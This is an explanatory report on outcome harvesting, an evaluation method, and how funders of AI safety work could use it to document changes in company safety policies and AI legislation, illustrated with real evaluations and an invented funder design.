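# Outcome harvesting for AI safety: documenting changes in norms, practices and policy

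## What outcome harvesting is and where it came from

Outcome harvesting is a method for evaluating programmes that try to change how other people and organisations behave. The evaluator collects evidence of changes that have already happened, works backwards to find out whether the programme contributed to them, and checks the findings with knowledgeable people independent of the programme. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluator based in Rio de Janeiro, developed the method with colleagues, and they have used it in fields from human rights advocacy to water and sanitation. It can also help people who run or fund AI safety work, because much of that work aims to change what companies and governments do.

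A harvest yields a set of short, checkable texts called outcome statements. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012) call them "outcome descriptions" and give a real example in *Outcome Harvesting*, a brief for grant makers and evaluators. The example states the change in one sentence: in 2009 the Palestinian Authority revived an employment fund for qualified people living in Palestine. It then describes the contribution, meaning how the programme helped. In 2007 the Democratic Workers Rights Centre presented a research report on the economic effects of unemployment. The Palestinian coalition of the Global Call to Action against Poverty followed up by talking to the government about a fund and mobilising the public. Its "Stand Up and Be Counted" campaign grew from an event with 10,000 people in 2006 to 1.2 million participants in 2008, over a quarter of the Palestinian population. The Ministry of Labour,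 which had initially resisted the proposal, began to rebuild the fund with civil society groups, and the coalition's supporters helped it find money from aid agencies and governments.

This account comes from the coalition. Wilson-Grau and Britt asked the organisations in their examples to describe the outcome and their own part in it, and they print no independent confirmation of this one. The coalition does not claim in the statement that unemployment fell.

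The example also illustrates most of the roles in a harvest. The *social actor* is the person, group or organisation that changed, here the Palestinian Authority and its ministry. The *change agent* is the person, organisation or programme whose influence is being evaluated, here the coalition. The *harvester* runs the harvest, from inside or outside the change agent. The *harvest user* will use the findings to make a decision, as a foundation might when considering whether to renew the coalition's grant. Evidence comes from two kinds of informant. A *source* belongs to the change agent and reports what changed and how it happened, like a coalition organiser who sat in on the talks with the ministry. A *substantiator* knows about the change but is independent of the change agent, and could be an official at an aid agency that paid into the fund.

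### What counts as an outcome

In outcome harvesting, an outcome is an observable change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, policies or practices of a person, group or organisation. BCcampus' *Outcome Harvesting*, a 2026 textbook chapter, reproduces some of Wilson-Grau's examples from policy advocacy: a minister publicly declares that she will hold untendered contracts below 5 per cent, two political parties stop competing and propose transparency legislation together, and a legislature passes an anti-corruption law. In the same examples, a coalition's campaign and a 2007 research report are not outcomes, because the people behind the programme produced them. Better health, learning or employment among the people a policy is meant to benefit is not an outcome either. Wilson-Grau called this the impact of the policy change, and a harvest does not measure it.

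Outcomes can be unwelcome. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting*, a page on a guidance website for evaluators, reports that the aid organisation CARE harvested 46 outcomes from a three-year project on labour rights in Bangladesh's garment industry, and that encouraging women to raise demands with their employers had put the women at considerable risk. Wilson-Grau and Britt also count it as an outcome when a change agent persuades a social actor not to take a harmful step, though they admit that this is awkward to write down as a change.

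### Working backwards

An outcome harvester first asks what changed, planned or not, and only then whether the programme helped. Wilson-Grau and Britt compare this to forensic science, where the investigator begins with the event and looks for what led to it. In most programmes, managers instead start by drawing up a results framework, often a "logical framework" or logframe, which is a table of planned activities and expected results with an indicator for each. Later an evaluator checks whether the planned results occurred.

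If the Palestinian coalition's plan had promised a new unemployment benefit by 2009, an evaluator who compared the results with the plan would have recorded a failure and might never have looked at the employment fund. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, had a milder version of this problem in Uganda. Its project on access to justice in land matters had changed, as had the situation around it, and the logical framework no longer matched either. The organisation turned to outcome harvesting as a fallback.

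Working backwards makes it easier to miss results, because the evaluator doesn't start from a list of planned results to check and depends on what the informants happen to know. Wilson-Grau and Britt accept that no harvest will be exhaustive, and they warn that people who report on their own work are less likely to recall and report its bad effects.

### From outcome mapping to outcome harvesting

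The idea of an outcome as changed behaviour comes from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian body that funds research in developing countries. Its evaluation unit worked with Barry Kibel of the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, who had devised Outcome Engineering, a method for social services in the United States. Kibel's unit of analysis was the individual client, but IDRC needed a method that would work for organisations and networks. It adapted Kibel's method and tested the new version with a rural foundation in Senegal, a development project in the Indian state of Nagaland and the secretariat of a network of model forests in Canada. *Outcome Mapping* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo, 2001) sets out the adapted method and the reasoning behind it.

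Earl and her co-authors objected to the demand that aid agencies prove their impact. Large and lasting improvements in people's lives usually have many causes, and no single agency can realistically take full credit for them. Earl and her co-authors also argued that the better an aid programme works, the more local people take it over, so the outside agency has the least influence at the stage when its donors want it to claim results. They proposed looking instead at people's behaviour, which a programme influences more directly. Evaluators of a clean-water programme would traditionally count the filters installed and measure contaminants before and after. Under the proposal, they would find out whether the people in charge of the water do what is needed to keep it clean, such as monitoring it, changing the filters and calling in experts when necessary.

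Outcome mapping works best when it starts at the planning stage. Staff choose the "boundary partners" they will work with directly and write down the changes they hope to see in each. Wilson-Grau kept the focus on behaviour but removed the need to predict it. The definition of an outcome also became broader. Earl and colleagues limited outcomes to the people and organisations a programme works with directly. Wilson-Grau and Britt, who credit IDRC with the definition, drop that limit and add policies and practices. The broader definition is important for work on legislation or company policy, because the body that changes may have had no direct dealings with the group that influenced it.

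The other influence was utilisation-focused evaluation, developed by the American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton, who also wrote the foreword to the IDRC manual. In this approach, the evaluator designs the study around the people who will use the findings and how they intend to use them. Outcome harvesting therefore gives a prominent role to the harvest user, who helps to set the questions and decides how much evidence is enough.

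Wilson-Grau began this work in 2002 and went on to lead more than fifty evaluations involving almost 500 organisations. In one of the larger ones, in 2011, three evaluators harvested 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of the UN Trust Fund to End Violence against Women. The Ford Foundation's Middle East and North Africa office in Cairo funded the brief, which came out in May 2012 and was revised in November 2013. Also in 2013, the evaluation office of the United Nations Development Programme chose the method as one of eleven promising innovations in monitoring and evaluation, according to an earlier version of BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting*. The fullest treatment is Wilson-Grau's book *Outcome Harvesting* (Information Age Publishing, 2018), which many people cite as 2019, the date on its imprint.

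### Six steps and nine principles

Wilson-Grau and Britt divide a harvest into six steps.

1. The harvester and the harvest users agree on the questions that the harvest should answer and on the information they need for that.
2. The harvester reads reports, press releases and other records and drafts outcome statements from them.
3. Sources from the change agent correct the drafts, fill in what is missing and add outcomes that the documents left out.
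4. The harvester asks independent informants whether they agree with the statements, or with a sample of them.
5. The harvester sorts the finished statements, looks for patterns and uses them to answer the questions from the first step.
6. The harvester helps the harvest users to discuss the answers and what to do about them.

The order of the steps is not strict, and harvesters often go back to an earlier one when new information turns up. Some teachers also count the steps differently. Goele Scheers, one of the colleagues who developed the method with Wilson-Grau, presents the same work in five steps in *Outcome Harvesting & the Emerging Intersections with AI* (Scheers, 2026), her slides for a February 2026 webinar. She combines reading documents and working with sources into one step, "harvest outcomes". She also requires an outcome to be significant, as well as observable and influenced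 by the programme. Wilson-Grau and Britt instead let harvest users decide whether to request a note on significance, meaning why the change matters and to whom.

Wilson-Grau treated the steps as adjustable. In a post for the American Evaluation Association's blog, he wrote that in over fifty evaluations he had never applied the method the same way twice. A harvester could change or skip a step, even the independent check, as long as they followed the underlying principles. But Patton quotes him as "concerned if not anguished" to find as many misuses of the method as creative advances. Wilson-Grau attributed most of the faulty harvests to evaluators who had misunderstood or ignored the principles, so he wrote the principles out, listing ten in his blog post and nine in the book.

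Five of the nine principles cover how the harvester should work. The harvester should keep the harvest useful to its users throughout, involve other people to the degree that suits the case, and coach sources to formulate outcome statements themselves. The harvester should also collect less, because a smaller harvest is more useful, and learn the method by doing it. The other four principles cover the content. The outcomes should be social changes, by which Wilson-Grau meant people and organisations changing the way they do things. Each outcome should be stated as a change that somebody can observe or otherwise verify, and the harvester should establish that the programme plausibly influenced it. The outcomes should also be credible enough, as judged by the harvest users.

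Practitioners still disagree about how much freedom this leaves. The Danish Institute for Human Rights tells its staff and partners that they may amend the six steps but must always respect the nine principles. BetterEvaluation holds that a sound harvest requires applying all six steps rigorously. How much a team can adapt the method depends largely on who will use the findings. A team that wants to learn from its own year's work can perhaps skip the independent check, but a funder deciding on a large grant would be unwise to accept a harvest without one.

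### Two differences between guides

The brief and newer guidance use the term "change agent" differently. In the brief, the change agent is the body under evaluation. In the later version of BetterEvaluation's page, it is an intermediary outside the project. The project works with the change agent, who in turn influences a social actor whom the project may not know. If a research institute advises civil servants, who then persuade their minister to rewrite a regulation, Wilson-Grau and Britt would call the institute the change agent, while BetterEvaluation would use the term for the civil servants. The newer usage has the advantage of requiring the harvester to describe the intermediary's role, but a reader who confuses the two meanings will credit the wrong party.

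The sources also differ on whether changes in attitude count as outcomes. BetterEvaluation now includes changes in attitude and belief, even those nobody can observe. Michelle Garred and Min Ma have written a guide, revised in 2024, to including attitudes in the method. The Outcome Harvesting practitioners' website lists it as an adaptation in *General OH Resources*. Wilson-Grau and Britt are stricter, counting greater awareness or commitment only if there is evidence that behaviour, relationships, actions, policies or practices changed with it.

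From here on, this report uses both terms as the brief does. The change agent is the body under evaluation, and a change of mind counts as an outcome only when it comes with a change of conduct. This stricter rule suits work on companies and governments, because outsiders can check a published policy but not the private beliefs of the people who wrote it. A public statement, such as the minister's declaration about untendered contracts, can still count, because making it is an act that others can verify. A source's impression that an executive worries more about risk than before would not be enough.

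### When the method fits

Wilson-Grau and Britt recommend a harvest when its users care more about what a programme achieved than about what it did, and when nobody understands cause and effect well enough to predict the results. Often this is because many actors are working on the same decision. They consider advocacy, campaigning and policy work ideal candidates. The harvester needs informants who know what happened and will say so on the record, and time to interview them, especially about changes from years ago. The harvester also needs some skill to write good outcome statements.

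BetterEvaluation advises using a different method where good evidence already shows that an activity works, or where a project closely follows a theory of change (a written account of how its activities should lead to its results). For example, the evaluator of a vaccination campaign with a proven vaccine should count vaccinations and cases of disease. Outcome harvesting is also poorly suited to judging efficiency or measuring how much better off people are. Wilson-Grau required a plausible cause-and-effect link between programme and outcome, though he did not claim that the programme was the sole cause. BCcampus therefore goes too far when it says that the method does not try to assess causality at all.

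Outcome harvesting tends to suit decisions about AI, in companies and in law, because their causes are hard to trace and their results are hard to predict. A company may let outside researchers test a model before release because its managers read a critical paper, listened to their own staff, watched a competitor do the same or hoped to get ahead of a regulator, and outsiders seldom learn which reason mattered most. A bill on AI goes through drafts, committees and meetings with lobbyists, and a phrase from a research paper can reach the final text through an adviser whom the researchers never met. People who work on such decisions can rarely say in advance which company will act or how a clause will read, so a results framework written at the start of a three-year grant may well list the wrong results. A funder can't learn much about whether the grant made a difference by counting papers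 and workshops. Some AI safety work doesn't need a harvest because its results can be measured directly. For example, a team that tries to make a model refuse a certain kind of request can count the refusals before and after.

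## Deciding what the harvest is for and what it will cover

The harvester and the harvest users first agree on who will use the findings and for which decision. In one design that Wilson-Grau and Britt describe, the users were the managers of a donor's grants for strengthening global civil society. They wanted a record of eight years of grant making and a better strategy for similar grants. The grantees were an audience for the report but not its intended users.

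A harvest for a funder can affect budgets, which gives sources a reason to make themselves look good. If the harvest is for the change agent's managers, staff may talk more openly about what went wrong, but outsiders have less reason to trust the result. A harvest can serve both groups, but it will need more questions and take more of everyone's time.

### The questions

Wilson-Grau and Britt want each harvest to answer "useful questions", meaning ones whose answers the users can act on. In one harvest, a donor's managers asked how their grantees had together made global governance more democratic, and what that meant for the strategy. In another, the managers of a national programme for rights holders had to allocate funds for the next three years, so they asked whether the outcomes of 2009–2011 showed progress towards their objectives and whether the work had been cost-effective.

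The harvester could answer only part of this. He set out the outcomes for each part of the programme next to its costs, but didn't know the organisation well enough to judge cost-effectiveness, so he proposed an internal discussion instead. The figures could also mislead. The gender equity team was credited with few outcomes because the harvester had filed each outcome under the main programme behind it, and this team's job was to support the others. An AI safety group that trains other groups' policy staff would look weak for the same reason, so users and harvester should agree at the start how to classify outcomes.

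### The change agent

The choice of change agent determines what kind of contribution a harvester can claim. In 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU's AI Act, which included a ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as by facial recognition cameras. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023), two digital rights organisations, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), campaigned for the ban and coordinated a wider coalition on the Act. Both received grants from the fund, which supports civil society groups that work on AI. A harvester could make at least four different claims about this vote.

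Suppose a harvest covers a single research paper on errors in facial recognition, and the claim is that a parliamentary adviser used the paper's error rates to argue for an amendment. This claim is narrow and fairly easy to check, because the adviser can confirm or deny it. Strictly, though, the change agent is the people who wrote the paper, and they may have done more than publish it. When a draft outcome credited a 2008 report with inspiring a new fund for women's organisations, the harvester asked the organisation behind the report whether it had also done something more active.

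If Access Now is the change agent, the claim covers everything its staff did about the ban, including the campaign and the coordination of the coalition. That scope suits a decision about Access Now's budget. But EDRi could claim a contribution to the same vote with equal justification, and anyone who added the two harvests would count the vote twice.

A research agenda, such as the study of bias in biometric systems, has no staff, budget or clear boundary. Here the claim would be that many studies together persuaded legislators that the problem was real. Research may well usually influence law this way, but the claim is hard to disprove. The harvester has to decide which papers belong to the agenda before looking at the results, or every paper that a legislator cited will be counted as part of it. Independent informants are scarce, because the people who know a field well enough to judge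 its influence tend to work in it.

If the harvest treats the fund's whole portfolio as the change agent, the harvester has to show both that the grants made the work possible and that the work influenced the vote. The grantees reported that the money let them add staff and skills. But Access Now and EDRi already had expertise in technology policy, and might have campaigned against facial recognition with other donors' money. A portfolio harvest counts a joint success only once and can show how the grantees' efforts fitted together, but it is less useful to a funder who must choose between grantees.

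In general, the change agent should be whatever the decision is about. A funder choosing between two grantees needs to treat each organisation as a separate change agent, while one deciding whether to stay in a field should treat its portfolio in that field as a single agent.

### Social actors and period

The harvester can name the social actors in advance or leave the list open. An open list helps the harvester catch unexpected outcomes. For example, the legal group Foxglove, a grantee of the European AI & Society Fund, supported a case in which a Kenyan judge ruled that foreign companies such as Facebook can't avoid accountability in Kenya's courts. A harvest limited to EU institutions would have missed that ruling. A fixed list lets the harvester search each actor's records in the same way and notice which actors did not change.

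An outcome has to fall within the chosen period, but the contribution to it may have been made years earlier. Short periods are easier for informants, and Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest collecting outcomes anywhere from monthly to yearly. Legislation often needs a longer period. The fund's grantees reported in April 2023, shortly before Parliament voted. A harvest that closed that month would have included campaigns but no vote. One that closed just after the vote would have included Parliament's position, which could still have changed in negotiations before the Act became law.

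Timing also depends on how predictable the results are. If managers are fairly sure what their work will produce, they can wait to harvest until the results are due. If they aren't, Wilson-Grau and Britt advise harvesting as soon as possible, so that managers learn what the programme is achieving while they can still adjust it.

### The harvester, the detail and the time

An internal harvester costs less and already knows the work and the people. An outsider is more credible to a sceptical board, and grantees may speak more freely to one than to the programme officer who approves their grants. For an organisation's first harvest, Wilson-Grau and Britt recommend a professional evaluator who knows the method. After that, trained staff could collect outcomes during the year and bring in an outsider before a large decision.

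The level of detail depends on what the users need to understand. In 2010 the aid organisation Oxfam Novib wanted to know in depth how its €22 million programme on livelihoods and political participation had worked. The harvesters wrote several paragraphs on each of nearly 200 outcomes, and the report ran to 400 pages. The 2011 harvest for the UN Trust Fund covered a larger portfolio, worth $48 million, but described each change in only a sentence or two and each contribution at about the same length. Short statements are enough to show patterns across many grantees, but they explain little about how any particular change came about, which people often dispute in AI policy.

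Each extra item also takes more of the sources' time, because they have to find records, sit for interviews and correct several drafts. In *From Interviews to Action*, Powell and Rassmann describe these long, probing interviews as the reason the method is hard to scale, and report on an evaluation that used an AI interviewer to conduct them. A small research group may have nobody to spare, so the harvester should say at the outset how many hours sources will need to give and cut the questions to fit.

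### How AI funders have assessed their work

Funders of AI work have so far mostly used methods other than outcome harvesting. The European AI & Society Fund's report covers sixteen organisations that began work in 2021. The fund arranged their accounts under its own objectives and indicators. The indicators include whether civil society groups have the skills for policy work on AI, and whether policymakers recognise their expertise and adopt their recommendations. A harvester would start from the changes and sort them later. Much of the report describes new posts, training, webinars and press coverage, which in a harvest would at most help to explain how a change came about.

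Some entries could become outcome statements with little extra work. For example, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out technical errors when the European Commission was asking standards bodies to draft standards, and the Commission corrected them. A harvester would need to add dates and compare the texts before and after the corrections.

The claims about Parliament's position need more support. Grantees described their work before the vote, and the fund added the result when it compiled the report. The fund quotes EDRi as saying that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements", but EDRi helped to coordinate the coalition. The fund also says that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through Parliament, acknowledged at public events the role of the facial recognition campaigns. It doesn't quote him, though, and he would be an obvious person for a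 harvester to interview. The fund describes no independent check of the grantees' claims. It does report, as a disappointment, that the grantees failed to secure an outright ban on using harmful AI technologies against migrants.

Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, hired Intention 2 Impact to look back at its programme The Tech We Want. Omidyar Network (2022) had announced a four-year, $8 million effort to support people and companies building alternatives to the dominant technology culture. Intention 2 Impact's *Learning from the Process and Outcomes of Funding Collective Action* describes a three-year initiative, with spending from 2021 to 2024. A harvester would have to settle those dates before deciding which outcomes to count.

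The evaluation firm Intention 2 Impact carried out the work between autumn 2024 and March 2025. It reviewed documents, traced how the programme had changed course, interviewed grantees, partners and staff, and worked through the findings with participants. Like a harvest, the work was retrospective and covered outcomes. But in its summary, the firm does not mention outcome statements, independent confirmation or outcome harvesting itself. The firm did know the method, because in 2021 it had published a practice note on harvesting policy outcomes for a group of funders concerned with transparency about who really owns companies (Sabarre, Bruno-van Vijfeijken and colleagues (2021), in *TAI Evaluation of Beneficial Ownership Policy Outcomes*).

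*Philanthropy as Risk Capital* (Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela, 2025) combines the evaluation with early lessons from Omidyar Network's grants on generative AI and consultations with 29 stakeholders about strategy. It advises philanthropists on how to share lessons and encourage others to act. A range of opinions is useful for that purpose, but a harvester would ask outside informants narrower questions, such as whether a particular company changed its practice and what part a grantee played.

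The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's IDRC, where outcome mapping began, jointly fund a £63.6 million programme of research on AI in Africa and Asia. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review of the programme, mentions a "storytelling and outcome harvesting initiative" but scores the programme against a logframe. For instance, it reports that the programme's evidence informed eleven new policies or regulations, exactly the target. A harvest would replace that total with a checkable statement about each policy. The initiative's stated aim is to share lessons and success stories, which is a weakness because people looking for successes are unlikely to report harm. The programme is mainly about development, but IDRC has since announced a hub at the University of Cape Town that will work on African priorities in AI safety.

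Four web searches in October 2026 found no published outcome harvest of an AI safety programme or results from the IDRC and FCDO initiative. A search this small could easily have missed something, and funders may not publish such evaluations.

### An invented design

The funder in this example, its grantees and its budget are invented. The funder has spent $12 million since mid-2022 on fourteen organisations. Six test AI models from outside the companies that build them, and eight do policy research. In March 2027 the funder's board will decide whether to renew support for either kind of work. The first question is about red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous capabilities.

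| Choice | Invented funder's design |
|---|---|
| Users | The board and the programme director |
| Decision | Whether to renew support for outside model testing, for policy research, or for both |
| Question 1 | What changed in companies' use of outside red-teaming, and how did the grantees contribute? |
| Question 2 | Which research terms entered binding texts, and how did the grantees contribute? |
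| Change agents | The six testing organisations as one group, the eight policy organisations as another |
| Social actors | Developers of the most capable AI models; legislatures and regulators that can issue binding rules |
| Period | Outcomes from January 2023 to November 2026; contributions from mid-2022 |
| Harvester | An outside evaluator who has no other contract with the funder or the grantees |
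| Detail | Two sentences on each change, a paragraph on the contribution and a note on other possible causes |
| Sources' time | Six hours per grantee, 84 hours in all |

The design treats the two groups separately because the board could renew one and drop the other. If a testing organisation and a policy organisation both contributed to a change, the harvester will record it once and name both groups, so that both get credit. Closing the period in November leaves about three months to check and discuss the findings before the board meets.

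Limiting the second question to binding texts keeps the search manageable and focused on terms that create legal duties. A minister may use a researcher's phrase in a speech without anyone having to act on it. The limit excludes voluntary codes, some of which may influence companies more than a vague statute does. The harvester can still record a code's effects under the first question if a company changes its testing practice in response.

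The board's decision is also contested outside this example. A writer involved with the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that outside evaluation makes sense only alongside regulations that don't exist, and that it draws effort away from passing them. If this is right, the grants could be harmful overall even if a company invited more outside testers. The harvester should ask grantees and outsiders whether anyone used outside testing as a reason to delay or weaken a rule. A harvest can document such cases, but it can't measure how many campaigns for regulation never began because the money and people went elsewhere.

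### Two failures of design

Some harvests include questions that no decision depends on. The board in the invented example could receive a long answer to "How has AI safety research influenced public debate?" and still not know which grants to renew. The users can test a question by saying what they would do if the answer were disappointing. If they would do the same thing whatever the answer, they should drop the question. Other bad signs are that the only named user is "the field" or that the report is due after the budget meeting. Sometimes the list of questions has grown because every department added one.

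A funder may also commission a harvest to justify a grant it has already renewed. Often you can tell because the renewal letter predates the harvester's contract. The instructions may ask for success stories, leave out years that went badly or let the grantee choose every outside informant. Wilson-Grau and Britt tell harvesters to warn sources that listing only good outcomes will suggest that the claims aren't credible or that the organisation takes too few risks, but this warning has little force when the funder wants only good news too.

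A harvest after renewal can still be worth doing if the funder is open about the timing and asks a question that bears on a decision it hasn't yet made. After renewing its testing grants, the invented board could ask which kinds of testing had led companies to act, and use the answer to divide the next year's money.

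## Finding changes and writing outcome statements

The harvester starts with the change agent's documents, because reading them doesn't take up the sources' time, and notes what is missing from each draft statement. If there are no written records, Wilson-Grau and Britt say the harvester should interview people instead, including members of the organisation that changed.

The harvester then sends the drafts to the sources with questions. One draft in the brief said only that a women's fund "is created in the United States", so the harvester asked in the margin who had created it, when and exactly where. Such a draft usually goes back and forth several times, which Wilson-Grau and Britt call "ping-ponging". If a source has no exact figure, the harvester can offer ranges, for example by asking whether five to ten people, about 100 or nearly 1,000 demanded land.

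Sources who only correct drafts may not mention a change that the documents left out. BetterEvaluation therefore advises harvesters to ask open questions as well. A harvester could ask an AI policy group, "What did any company or public body do differently last year?" The question "Did the company change its testing policy because of your report?" is worse because it contains the actor, the change and the cause, so an obliging source can just say yes.

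Sources also need to know from the start that they will be on the record. Speaking on the record can be difficult in AI safety, where a researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company whose model they tested. The harvester can offer to publish a version without the sensitive details, but should keep the statement only if somebody can still check the evidence.

### Public records of change in AI safety

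The change agent's files mostly describe its own work, so the harvester also reads what the social actors publish. Companies' safety frameworks and system cards are especially useful. A safety framework contains a company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
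|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of a safety framework | Which rules the company adopted or dropped, and when | Whether staff follow the rules, or why the company changed them |
| System cards | What the company reported about a model's tests and safeguards | That the account is complete, or that the tests affected the release |
| Statutes and their drafts | At what stage a phrase or duty entered or left the text | Who first suggested it, or whether anyone complies |
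| Responses to public consultations | What an organisation asked for, and when | That officials read the response or acted on it |
| Archived web pages | What a page contained on the day the archive copied it | The exact date of a change, or what the company did in practice |

Suppose an archive copied a company's page on 3 March and again on 20 April, and a sentence is missing from the second copy. The company removed it between those dates, so the outcome statement should give both. The harvester should also look for the sentence elsewhere on the site, because the company may only have moved it.

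Gaps in a record are harder to interpret. If a system card doesn't mention outside testers, the company may not have used any, or it may have left them out. Consultation responses can also mislead. When a regulator adopts wording that a research group proposed, the group will naturally see its own influence, but other organisations may have proposed the same thing.

### The parts of a statement

An outcome statement has to cover who changed what, when and where, and how the change agent contributed. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *How to work with outcome statements* also requires it to cover the significance of the change and what others contributed to it.

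Scheers gives an example from Mongolia. In July 2018 the Ministry of Labour and Social Protection involved 13 disabled people's organisations in drafting the chapter on disability in an employment law. According to the contribution section, the organisations had sent the ministry a paper with recommendations in May. In June a partner in the programme met the ministry three times and lobbied for a drafting group, then gave the group technical and logistical help. According to the significance section, these organisations had no previous dialogue with the ministry.

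The outcome, that the ministry let the organisations take part, is modest and easy to check. The significance section adds a prediction that the law will bring more disabled people into work. No informant could have confirmed that in 2018, so a harvester should label it as an expectation.

Wilson-Grau and Britt use the acronym SMART to judge whether a statement is good enough. Managers know it as a test for targets, usually with A for "achievable" and T for "time-bound". The brief applies it to changes that have already happened and gives the letters its own meanings:

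- **Specific:** a user who doesn't know the subject can understand who changed what, when and where, and how the change agent contributed.
- **Measurable:** the statement contains facts, in numbers or words, that anyone could verify.
- **Achieved:** there is a plausible link between the change and what the change agent did.
- **Relevant:** the change is a significant step towards the impact that the change agent wants, and the people describing it are in a position to know.
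- **Timely:** the change happened within the period of the harvest, though the contribution may be older.

Read literally, "relevant" would rule out every harmful outcome, since harm is not a step towards what the change agent wants. But the same brief tells harvesters to ask for negative outcomes, so it makes sense to count a significant step in the wrong direction as relevant too.

Even an approved statement can fall short of these criteria. According to one in the brief, Iran's interior ministry "(or the Secret Service)" released a human rights defender in mid-September 2011, after five months in prison. The statement makes clear that the success was limited, since she was on bail and would face charges. But a reader still can't tell which body decided to release her, and so whom the campaign for her release had influenced.

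### Public statements, written rules and observed practice

BetterEvaluation's examples of outcomes include a president's public commitment to transparency, a new anti-corruption law, and a third successive government publishing its procurement records. Each of these needs different evidence.

Suppose the head of an AI company says at a conference that the company will publish a risk report with every major model. A recording is enough to prove she said this, and the harvester should quote her exactly, because "we will" and "we hope to" are different commitments. If the company later adds the promise to its safety framework, the harvester needs the dated text and the previous version to show that the rule is new.

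To show that a company has made a practice of publishing risk reports, the harvester has to compare the reports with a full list of the company's major models. A single report is an action, while reports for three models in a row begin to look like a practice. Outsiders may not know about models the company uses only internally, so the harvester should ask staff or outside testers whether the list is complete.

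Harvesters can easily overstate an outcome by writing "the company now publishes risk reports" when it has only promised to. They can also mistake a new rule for a change in conduct. If the company had published such reports for two years before it wrote the rule, the outcome is that it made an existing practice official.

### Strengthening a weak statement

Nobody could confirm or refute the claim "AI companies are retreating from safety pledges", because it doesn't include a company, pledge or date. "Retreating" is also a judgement about a change that the sentence doesn't describe.

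A first revision might be "In 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy". Readers now know that the claim is about Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but they still can't look up what changed, and the company could dispute the word "weakened". A stronger version would be:

> On 24 February 2026 Anthropic put into effect version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its most capable models. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

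To check this, the harvester would save dated copies of version 3.0 and the version it replaced, then search all of the new text in case the pledge survives in another form. Press reports help to show what the change meant. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) cover the new policy, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The statement therefore shouldn't claim that Anthropic has ruled out pausing altogether.

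Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. These should have their own outcome statement, because a board that read only about the pledge would get a one-sided picture of the new policy. Neither statement would show what Anthropic has done in practice. To support the original claim about "AI companies", the harvester would also need a separate statement for each of the other companies.

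According to Semafor's headline, Anthropic made the change to avoid slower development. The condition about competitors fits this, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. The harvester should quote and attribute Anthropic's explanation, but keep it out of the sentence that describes the change. Anyone can check the change by comparing the two texts, but the explanation comes from a company with an interest in how its decision looks.

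### Writing the contribution to an unwelcome outcome

Many AI safety groups would regard the loss of the pledge as a setback, and a group that had helped to bring it about would be tempted to leave it out. Suppose that one of the policy grantees in the invented funder's portfolio had argued against pauses by single companies. Its contribution, which is also invented, could read:

> In a paper published in October 2025, the institute argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little while its competitors continued. In November the institute's director presented the paper to three of the company's policy staff. The institute wanted developers to agree on a joint pause and did not intend the company to drop its own pledge.

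This text is as specific about dates and actions as a description of a success would be. It includes the institute's intention, but puts it last and doesn't treat it as cancelling the contribution. A phrase such as "the institute engaged with the company on its policy" would hide what the director argued for. The harvester would separately test whether the meeting made any difference, in the same way as for a welcome outcome.

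If a grantee had campaigned to keep the pledge and lost, it would not have contributed to the change, and the harvester should record the failed campaign separately.

### Common shortcomings

Change agents often report greater awareness of a problem. After briefing twenty legislators, a group might write that "legislators now understand the risks of advanced AI." Under the stricter definition used here, the harvester would ask what those legislators did after the briefing. If one of them requested a hearing, the request is the outcome and the briefing is part of the contribution. If none of them did anything, the group has only carried out an activity.

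Prevented actions are harder to document, because the harvester needs evidence that the social actor was about to do something. The statement "In March the committee's draft deleted the duty to report incidents, and in May the committee voted to restore it" can be checked because both events left a record, whereas "We stopped the committee from weakening the bill" can't be checked on its own. The harvester should leave the claim out if no draft, public notice or insider's testimony shows what was planned.

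People who report on their own work tend to leave out its harms, but a harvest can still find them, as CARE's did in OIKKO, its garment industry project in Bangladesh. According to CARE's *Outcome Harvesting evaluation OIKKO (Unity)* (2018), the organisation and three local partners formed solidarity groups of women garment workers and trained trade union leaders. CARE's own staff carried out the evaluation with support from an external evaluator. The main informants were garment workers, organisers of the workers' groups and union officials (Smith, Aziz and Sutcliffe, 2019).

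The evaluators drew fifteen findings from the 46 outcomes. CARE reports that in seventeen of them, women raised demands at work or in their communities, either for the first time or in a significantly new way. Twelve of the demands got a response from those responsible. CARE International UK's *What's the most effective way to promote change for women* (2019) describes, for example, a worker who claimed her sixteen weeks of maternity pay and another who demanded that her factory raise salaries to the legal minimum.

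The evaluation counted the risk to workers who raised demands as a negative outcome. By the brief's definition, though, the risk becomes an outcome only when somebody acts on it, for instance when an employer threatens or dismisses a worker. Neither CARE's project page nor the article by CARE International UK mentions this risk, so a funder who read only those would have learned about the gains but not the danger to the women.

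The evaluation was designed to look for negative and unexpected outcomes, and it drew on information from the workers, who were in danger. Both choices probably made the harm easier to find. An organisation that encourages employees of AI companies to speak up about safety could likewise ask them whether they lost work, a promotion or access to information afterwards.

### Changes that the sources do not know about

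A harvest captures only the changes that somebody involved knows about, and in AI policy the change agent may not hear about changes it influenced. A company can adopt a research group's test without telling the group, and a civil servant can copy a definition from a paper without citing it. Interviewing more of the change agent's staff won't solve this, because they are likely to know about the same changes.

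One remedy is to search from the social actor's side, using a fixed list of companies and public bodies. The harvester checks their records and, before mentioning the change agent, asks people inside those organisations what changed and why. An official who names the research group unprompted provides better evidence than one who agrees with a statement that already names it. The harvester should expect to discard many of the changes found this way because they will have nothing to do with the change agent.

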